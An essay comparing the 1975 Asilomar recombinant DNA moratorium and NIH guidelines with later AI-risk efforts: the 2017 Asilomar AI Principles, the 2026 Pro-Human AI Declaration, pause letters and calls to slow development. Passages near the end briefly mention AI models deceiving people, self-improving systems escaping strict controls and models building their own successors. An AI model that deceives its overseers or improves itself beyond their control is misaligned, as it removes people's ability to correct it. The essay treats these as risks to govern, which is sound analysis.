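# Expert and community initiatives on AI risk, compared with the 1975 Asilomar process

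## The 1975 Asilomar process and how it worked

In the Asilomar process, which ran from 1973 to 1976, molecular biologists warned that their own experiments with recombinant DNA might be dangerous. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. The biologists halted some of the experiments, met at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of their research, then made similar rules a condition of its grants.

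People worried about new technologies have pointed to Asilomar ever since. AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up principles for their field, and biologists returned in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Later accounts of the 1975 process disagree about dates, attendance and what the scientists asked for, so the letters and reports of the time are the better guide on those points.

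### The alarm and the moratorium

The alarm started with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated early polio vaccine given to millions of people, apparently without harm. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the virus to carry genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to insert SV40 genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and grow it in *Escherichia coli*, a species with strains that live in the human gut.

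Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH through most of the controversy, quoted Pollack's later description of the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recalled in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

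Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and had suspended the work by the winter of 1971. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that his laboratory had already joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, but that nobody there put the hybrid into a living cell. Mertz gave up her project, partly because she doubted that scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all. In 1972 she and a colleague nonetheless found a much easier way to join any two pieces of DNA. Someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried her new hybrid in *E. coli*, and she said she had sterilised it instead.

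In January 1973 Berg convened a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses in the laboratory. He told the attendees that doing nothing would be to "play Russian roulette" with their own health and other people's. Francis Black of Yale argued that even if five or ten people died, that might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. After the meeting, Berg tested his own staff and found that all of them carried antibodies to SV40, though none was ill.

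A few months later, concern about tumour viruses widened to gene splicing in general. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had joined DNA from two bacterial plasmids and got the hybrid to copy itself in *E. coli*. Boyer announced the result at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire from 11 to 15 June 1973. Most of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter that followed, Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's co-chairs, warned that certain hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop the research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* places the call for a halt at this conference, which is a year too early.

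The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. *Science* printed its letter on 26 July. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven signatories who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

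- **Type 1:** building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or a capacity to make toxins, that those bacteria do not already have.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked colleagues to weigh carefully, but not to defer, experiments that joined animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium was an agreed halt to a defined kind of work until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards, and it covered much less than all recombinant DNA research. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile science would have to wait.

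Many scientists disliked the letter, but *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that everyone complied. The letter provided for no inspections, so one can safely say only that no violation came to light.

### The meeting of February 1975

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants at the meeting of 24 to 27 February, of whom 83 came from US institutions, 51 came from abroad and 21 were journalists. Without the journalists, the total is 134, the figure in Time's *Doomsday*. Histories commonly give the attendance as 140 or 150 scientists.

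The Academy sponsored the conference, and the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer organised it. They invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts on its possible hazards. They did not seek official delegates from governments or scientific bodies.

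Working groups had met beforehand and brought draft recommendations on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. In their free time, participants also held workshops on how to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The organisers later gave these workshops some of the credit for the agreement, since weakened organisms offered a way to resume the research while guarding against its dangers.

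At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a provisional statement. On the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted on amendments by show of hands. Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg opposed any declaration (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*), but the great majority accepted the recommendations. The organisers then rewrote the text to reflect the votes and some later written comments, so the participants never voted on the final wording. The meeting also left open who would enforce the rules. The participants never discussed the draft's section on how US institutions might monitor compliance, and the organisers dropped it from the statement and put a rough model of monitoring in an appendix.

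### How the rules matched containment to risk

The Academy approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) on 20 May 1975. The statement based its recommendations on two principles. Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody could yet measure the risk, the statement advised starting with strict containment and adjusting it as evidence came in.

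The 1975 Asilomar conference set out four containment levels, with stricter safeguards for higher estimated risk. Some safeguards were physical, such as air locks. Others were biological and depended on the choice of host (the cell in which the foreign DNA grows) and vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into the cell).

| Level in 1975 | Intended for | Physical safeguards | Biological safeguards |
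|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None specified |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should be no more harmful, or harder to treat, than the original | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing hosts and vectors, with safer ones as they become available |
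| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that of the surroundings | Hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, a shower at every exit, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors that grow only in the laboratory |

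A few experiments fell outside the scheme because the organisers judged that no available safeguard was good enough. These experiments used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, used toxin genes, or involved more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products.

The NIH's advisory committee spent about a year and a half turning these principles into detailed guidelines, which the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, announced on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how they worked. The committee split the single scale of 1975 into two, one for physical containment and one for biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment, for work in *E. coli*, ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard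 laboratory strain, K-12, which does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside special conditions, and EK3 required the same result to be confirmed in animals. Stronger safeguards on one scale could make up for weaker ones on the other.

Suppose that a researcher in January 1977 wanted to do the experiment Mertz had abandoned and put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. The guidelines' forbidden list included tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, but the institute rated SV40 as low risk, so the researcher could proceed. For DNA from an animal virus in *E. coli*, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, which left only P4 with EK2. The researcher therefore needed access to one of the few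 P4 facilities, and a weakened strain and vector that the NIH director had certified. The requirement dropped to P3 with EK2 once the researcher had isolated a single line of bacteria with a known piece of the viral DNA and shown that it carried no harmful genes.

The 1975 Asilomar statement had recommended only moderate containment and a weakened host in the same case, so the funding agency was stricter here than the scientists had been.

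### Why the rules held

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, and it could withdraw funding from researchers who ignored the guidelines. This gave the guidelines a means of enforcement that the 1975 statement lacked.

Under the procedure Singer described, a scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazards, name the containment measures and include a certificate that the facilities and training existed. The university had to set up a biohazard committee to examine the equipment. The NIH panels that already judged the scientific merit of each application then reviewed the applicant's estimate of the risk, and unresolved disagreements went to the advisory committee or its NIH office. Biologists did not have to get used to a new regulator, because the safety check was part of a peer review system that they already knew and relied on for funding.

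The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* lists both professional obligation and the threat to funding as reasons researchers complied. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute because the NIH could revise them quickly. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

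The rules held best where scientists depended on grants and had no product to rush to market. The first guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977, four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied the rules to their own grantees. Singer could report only that most privately funded researchers were expected to comply voluntarily, although the National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to bring the few private laboratories into line. Yi cites a breach even among academics, at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene, and sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the commercial contest that followed Asilomar.

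### What the meeting left out, and who was missing

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding biological warfare from the discussion. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group had wanted the final declaration to urge an international treaty against genetically altered microbes for military use, but the organisers left the passage out. Cobb reports that when participants pressed the point in the last session, Berg offered a milder sentence saying that some experiments should not be done at all with the containment then available. By then the Soviet Union had started a secret weapons programme that used recombinant DNA.

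The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but it seems to have been mostly about liability. One of the four non-scientists who took part recalled, in an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, that their task was to make the scientists see how severe the sanctions would be if an organism escaped and did harm. The summary statement does not discuss the genetic alteration of human beings. It does not mention ownership either, even though Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and Berg knew of the effort.

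Matthew Meselson's absence is hard to explain. He was a Harvard expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, but Cobb found no sign that anyone considered inviting him. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, joined the organising committee but did none of its work. He pleaded illness, though a colleague remembered him as thinking "the whole damn thing was wrong". Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of genetic engineering, sent a document but no representative. One of its members said that a single left-winger among 150 would have been "a set-up". Brenner later said that the real discussion had been among fairly old people, and that the graduate students kept quiet.

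### Two objections

Some critics see these gaps as signs of a flaw in the whole design, in which experts settled a public question among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy objected early on that the issues at Asilomar went "far beyond" the scientists' technical competence (quoted in Hurlbut, 2019). The argument returned in 2015, when biologists proposed to handle the editing of human genes in a similar way. In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff (2015) answered that the human genome belongs to every member of the species and that decisions about altering it must be "accountable to humanity as a whole". In *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argued that expert calls for a moratorium cannot stand in for a richer public debate. Because the narrow 1975 agenda treated the problem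 as laboratory safety, laboratory scientists looked like the natural people to solve it.

Berg replied that gene therapy, genetic screening and engineered crops were still far off in 1975. The scientists had three days to address an urgent question they had raised themselves, and they expected society to take up the other issues as they became pressing. He also thought the meeting had won the public's trust because the people with the most to lose from restrictions had raised the alarm, and because more than a tenth of the attendees were reporters, free to criticise what they heard.

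The timing argument is fair for gene therapy but weak for weapons, which Baltimore himself already treated as a serious matter. Reporters can let the public watch a decision being made, but not take part in it. Berg himself came close to conceding the critics' case when he explained that the participants compromised because they had a stake in seeing the science move forward and did not want others to set the rules.

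The wider public gained a say later, often by pressing for it. The NIH held a public hearing in February 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held stormy hearings on research at the local universities and set up a committee to review it, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth went to court. In July 1976 the NIH advisory committee consisted of thirteen life scientists and one professor of public affairs. In 1978 the government asked for lay members on the committee. Fredrickson worried that they would not follow the science, but he changed his mind when he saw that their presence eased the political tension. This is some evidence that a broader process could have worked from the start.

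The opposite objection is that the scientists frightened everyone over nothing. Berg largely agreed about the facts. By 2004 researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health, and biologists had learned that genes move between species in nature. He wrote that the field now overwhelmingly agreed with those who had said in 1975 that there was no risk. By Fredrickson's count, the alarm also led to half a decade of recrimination between scientists and the public after the meeting.

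Berg nonetheless defended the decision to be careful. In 1975 there were few data, and the two camps were arguing from intuition. The organisers had acknowledged in their statement that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected, and had called for regular reassessment. The NIH did relax the rules in January 1979, easing the requirements for work in *E. coli*. A delay of about seven months for two types of experiment, followed by a few years of precautions that loosened as evidence came in, seems a modest burden for protection against a danger that nobody could yet estimate. It would be much harder to justify if the rules had been difficult to undo.

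### The verdict of 2000, and six features for comparison

In 2000 many of the leaders of the original conference met again for its twenty-fifth anniversary. Participants at the meeting, sometimes called Asilomar 3, concluded that the model no longer suited current disputes. Berg agreed in 2004, arguing that in the 1970s the issue was new, the warning came from the researchers, and they had a plan in place before a permanent opposition could form. Stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops, he thought, involved economic interests and religious and moral conflicts that no meeting of experts could settle. He may have overstated the contrast, given the Stanford patent and the founding of Boyer's company, Genentech, in 1976, although few participants in 1975 had a financial stake in the outcome.

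Whether the Asilomar model can transfer to AI is a separate question. Six features of the 1975 process can be used to compare it with later initiatives.

| Feature | The Asilomar process |
|---|---|
| Who convened it | Five scientists, under the National Academy of Sciences |
| Who took part | 134 invited participants, nearly all of them scientists, and 21 journalists |
| Whether work stopped | Yes, for two defined types of experiment, from July 1974 until the meeting in February 1975 |
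| How specific the rules were | A containment level for each type of experiment, and a short list of experiments to defer |
| Who could enforce them | Nobody at first; from 1976 the NIH, which could withhold grants |
| How the public was involved | Through press reports in 1975, a hearing in 1976 and, after 1978, lay members of the NIH committee |

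## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, AI researchers, company leaders and scholars met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and agreed on 23 principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to keep new technologies from causing large-scale disasters, organized the meeting. AI researchers had gathered at Asilomar once before, and the chairs of that earlier group had thought the parallel with 1975 was weak.

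### Forerunners in 2009 and 2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants and gives the dates as 21 and 22 February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained that they had picked the site partly for its symbolism and hoped to write something as crisp as the 1975 report, but they saw few other similarities between the two meetings. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their technique was new and developing quickly, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed by the pace of their field.

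The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Panelists still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study the idea properly.

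About five years later, many researchers felt differently. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its goal, according to Galef (2015) in *AI Conference*, was to find research directions that would bring out the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported that the conference led to an open letter on research priorities, signed by more than 5,000 people, and a $10 million grant programme funded by Elon Musk, who had attended.

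### How the participants made the text

The institute held its next conference at Asilomar from 6 to 8 January 2017, after a two-day workshop for its grant recipients. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 156 attendees but omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk. Attendance was therefore close to the 155 of 1975, but the mix of people was different. Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee held posts at Google, Microsoft or IBM. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, were sponsors. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Jack Clark, all then connected with OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

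Well before the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views they found, and condensed the list into a set of principles by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the invitees and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small breakout groups added several principles, reworded others, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them backed.

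The 90 per cent agreement required for each principle was a much higher bar than the show of hands in 1975. If 150 people answered the final survey, 16 of them could block a principle. Such a rule strengthens the claim that the list represents the participants' views, but it also favours wording that people with different views can interpret differently. Principle 19, Capability Caution, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that he of course agreed, as any scientist would, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the same principle because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare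 for that. The organisers acknowledged the room for interpretation in a caveat, quoted by Inverse, that the collection was "by no means comprehensive" and open to differing interpretations.

### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 principles in three groups. Under the five on research issues, researchers should build beneficial intelligence, investors in AI should also fund work on making it beneficial, and developers should cooperate and talk to policymakers. The thirteen on ethics and values cover topics including privacy, the explanation of court decisions, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, on longer-term issues, deal with AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017. Only three of the principles contain the word "must", and the rest are about what people should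 do or what ought to be possible.

Principle 5, Race Avoidance, is typical. Teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but the list contains no such standards. Two companies that shared their safety test results would satisfy the principle, but arguably so would two companies that only met once a year to affirm the importance of safety.

Principle 21, Risks, is the closest to the thinking of 1975. It calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" for any risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones (an existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). Expected impact is roughly the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. The biologists in 1975 also wanted precautions to match the estimated risk, but they then estimated that risk for one type of experiment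 after another. Suppose one AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its next model at one in ten, and a rival with a similar model puts it at one in a million. Both could claim to comply with Principle 21, even though, read literally, it would require the first to make a hundred thousand times the effort of the second.

Principle 22 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Under the principle, systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or numbers "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It is striking that at least nine in ten participants accepted this, given that the 2009 panel had been skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Speakers at the workshop that week were still debating, though, whether self-improvement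 would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

The wording is also open to interpretation. It covers only systems *designed* to improve themselves, so a company whose engineers used each model to write most of the code for the next could argue that no single system was covered. The principle doesn't define "rapidly" or "strict". It also doesn't specify who must apply the measures, which could be the developer, a government or an outside inspector.

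### The principles beside the rules of 1975

The 23 principles do not define risk levels, set safeguards for each level, or list experiments to defer. An AI developer planning to train a new model in 2017 therefore could not use them to look up the required safeguards, the way a biologist planning an experiment in 1977 could use the NIH guidelines.

Some of this was unavoidable. The biologists in 1975 had a single technique to consider and long experience of keeping germs inside laboratories. No single scale of containment could have covered judges' use of algorithms, personal data and superintelligence, and the systems that most worried the participants in 2017 did not yet exist. But the organisers could have picked a narrower subject. They wanted to find out whether the field had any shared vision for AI, and breadth was useful for that.

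Like the AI principles, the biologists' rules had no enforcer when the 1975 meeting ended. They gained one only when the NIH tied its grants to them. The nearest equivalent for the AI principles was a resolution of the California legislature that expressed support for them as guiding values. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records that both houses passed it in 2018 with no "no" votes, and that a member introduced an almost identical one in 2023. The committee's analysis acknowledged that the principles were not legally binding, and nobody risked losing money or a licence by ignoring them.

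Because no one enforces the principles, much depends on who interprets them, as Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. Principle 17, for example, calls for respecting the civic processes on which a healthy society depends, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. Hibbard argued that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably.

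### Blue and Hogan's critique

The fullest criticism of the principles builds on the older complaint that the biologists of 1975 settled a public question among themselves. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute borrowed the worst features of the Asilomar model. They say it shut out the public, used the principles to set an agenda, and strengthened industry's control over the rules for AI.

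The agenda Blue and Hogan have in mind is longtermism, the view that a priority today should be protecting people in the distant future, above all from catastrophes that would cut off humanity's potential. They argue that the conference dwelt on doomsday speculation and drew attention away from harms that AI systems were already causing, such as surveillance and entrenched racism. The programme only partly supports this. Two of the five main sessions were about human-level AI and superintelligence, but the others dealt largely with economics, law, policy and ethics, and 18 of the 23 principles fall outside the longer-term group. Blue and Hogan's criticism of what the list omits is better supported. None of the principles mentions discrimination, working conditions or environmental damage. As they note, the principle on personal privacy gives people rights over data they generate but does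 not cover data that others collect about them.

Their account of who attended contains two mistakes. They say over 1,000 people did, several times the true number. They may have been thinking of signatures, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported that over 1,500 people had signed by the end of that month. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were conspicuously absent, but she attended as the head of a research group at Google. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic of the industry, spoke on a panel about AI and law, and the policy panel included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch.

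The charge of exclusion still holds after these corrections. The other five scholars on their list, among them Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, do not appear in Conn's list of attendees. Everyone came by invitation, and a few advocates among more than 150 people could not have outvoted the rest, although they might have helped to block a principle. The institute let anyone sign the finished text, but people outside the meeting did not help write it. In one respect the 2017 meeting was more closed than the 1975 one. More than a tenth of those present in 1975 were reporters, while the 2017 organisers published talks only if the speaker approved.

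On industry control, Blue and Hogan quote Berg's warning that scientists from publicly funded institutions must act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. AI in 2017 fits that description better than biology in 1975 did. But Blue and Hogan do not show that the principles gave companies any power they would otherwise have lacked. Their main example, Google's dismissal of its AI ethics researchers Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, is good evidence that principles do not restrain companies but little evidence about whether they deter regulators. California's experience is also inconclusive. Five years after endorsing the principles, its legislators were introducing AI bills, and the 2023 committee analysis lists two that had stalled, with no sign that the principles were the reason.

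### What company leaders did afterwards

According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI laboratories were among those who agreed to the principles. Their later conduct gives some idea of how much that agreement meant.

Musk endorsed the principles within weeks of the meeting. In March 2023 he signed the institute's call for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and by July he had launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). Amodei left OpenAI and became chief executive of a competitor, Anthropic. The principle on race avoidance concerns safety standards, not the number of competitors, so starting a rival firm does not breach it, though it does make cooperation on those standards harder.

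In 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and DeepMind's Shane Legg, who had all attended Asilomar, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement repeats the concern behind principle 21 but omits the requirement to plan. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei among them. The group also included Anca Dragan, who attended Asilomar in 2017 as a Berkeley professor and now leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

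The 2017 principle was that teams should cooperate. Nine years later, some of the same people were asking a government to make slowing down possible, which suggests that they no longer expect cooperation among companies to be enough. None of these statements committed a company to a particular safeguard, and principle 22 is too vague for an outsider to tell whether anyone has followed it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

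The institute had meanwhile grown more critical of the AI industry. In December 2025 it published a scorecard under a headline about AI companies falling short of their public commitments. On 4 March 2026 it announced a new set of principles. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive and one of the local organisers in 2017, now spoke of "Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". Hardin (2026) describes in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* how the coalition wrote the text at several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

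| Feature | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | Future of Life Institute, with a committee of seven academics and company researchers | Future of Life Institute, with a coalition of advocacy groups |
| Who took part | AI researchers, company leaders, scholars and a few rights advocates | Unions, faith groups, parents' groups, conservative and progressive organisations, and some AI researchers |
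| Whether work stopped | No | No, but the text calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold |
| How specific the rules were | 23 general principles | 33 principles, some of which a legislature could turn into law |
| Who could enforce them | Nobody | Nobody, unless legislators act on them |
| How the public was involved | Anyone could sign afterwards | Through member organisations and an opinion poll |

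*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) keeps some of the Asilomar text. It retains the sentence about humans choosing how and whether to delegate decisions, and the one about finding out why an AI system caused harm, adding "as well as who is responsible" to the second. Other provisions are stricter than in 2017. The Asilomar participants said that superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals, while the declaration would prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Principle 22 allowed self-improving systems under strict controls, but the declaration rules out designing systems that can improve themselves autonomously. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and for oversight that is "not industry self-regulation".

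Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Parents RISE!, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So far, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed. A few of the signatories had also been at Asilomar: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers; Whittaker, who now works for the Signal Foundation; and Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman's signature is surprising because company leaders, who had been prominent at the 2017 meeting, were in 2026 mainly the people the rules were aimed at.

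Such a wide coalition meant less precise agreement. The signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute, whereas in 2017 each principle needed 90% support for its exact wording. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, used this latitude to attach its own statement. It objected to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and asked for stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology, neither of which is among the 33 principles.

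The institute can fairly claim to have answered part of Blue and Hogan's complaint, since the coalition now includes organisations representing teachers, actors and parents, but the institute still convened it. The wider public took part through a web survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% of whom wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Respondents could approve or reject ideas that others had drafted, much as the public in 2017 could choose whether to sign the Asilomar principles.

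## Calls to pause AI development, and results that AI companies have withheld

In March 2023, six years after its meeting at Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause some of their work. By September 2026, three more prominent calls for restraint had followed, the last two from inside the companies. AI companies have also sometimes restrained themselves by delaying a training run, limiting access to a model or keeping a finding secret. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA both asked colleagues everywhere to defer two types of experiment and deferred those experiments themselves.

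### The 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

The 2023 letter appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every major developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

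The 2023 open letter was close in form to the 1974 letter, since it named a kind of work and asked everyone to stop it for a while. But it was harder to tell which work the 2023 letter covered. A biologist in 1974 knew before starting an experiment whether it would put viral DNA into a plasmid. The 2023 signatories did not explain how to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. Most of them were also not training such models, so they had nothing to give up.

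No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the request was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but it is less convincing about institutions, because auditors and shared protocols take years to build and that work can start before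 a dangerous model exists. The biologists of 1974 did some work of this kind during their seven months, drafting rules in working groups before they met.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Signatories of its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence want the prohibition to stay in place until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the statement in full.

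The statement sets no time limit and gives no test for either of its conditions. If 70% of AI researchers told a survey that superintelligence was safe, some signatories might see a broad consensus and others might not, and the statement does not name anyone to decide. It is also not addressed to anyone in particular. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. People normally call a halt that lasts until a condition is met a moratorium, but Russell is right that this case is unusual, because nobody had built superintelligence and so nobody had to abandon an experiment already under way. That also makes the prohibition easy to evade, since a company could train a series of stronger models and deny that any of them was superintelligence.

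The signatories were far more varied than in 1974. Besides Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, they included five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The institute did not name the head of any frontier AI company among them in its announcement. It also reported a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the stronger claim that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to come from the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, but a person can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence.

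### A request for the tools to slow down

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes critics' doubts about the report.

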